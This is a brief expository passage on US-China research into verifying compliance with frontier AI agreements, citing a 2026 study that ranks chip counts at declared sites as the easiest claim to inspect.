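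Researchers from the US and China are working on how to check compliance. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can test, and say that some of the available methods are more developed than others. A claim about the number of chips at a large declared site is probably the easiest to test, because inspectors can visit and count them.
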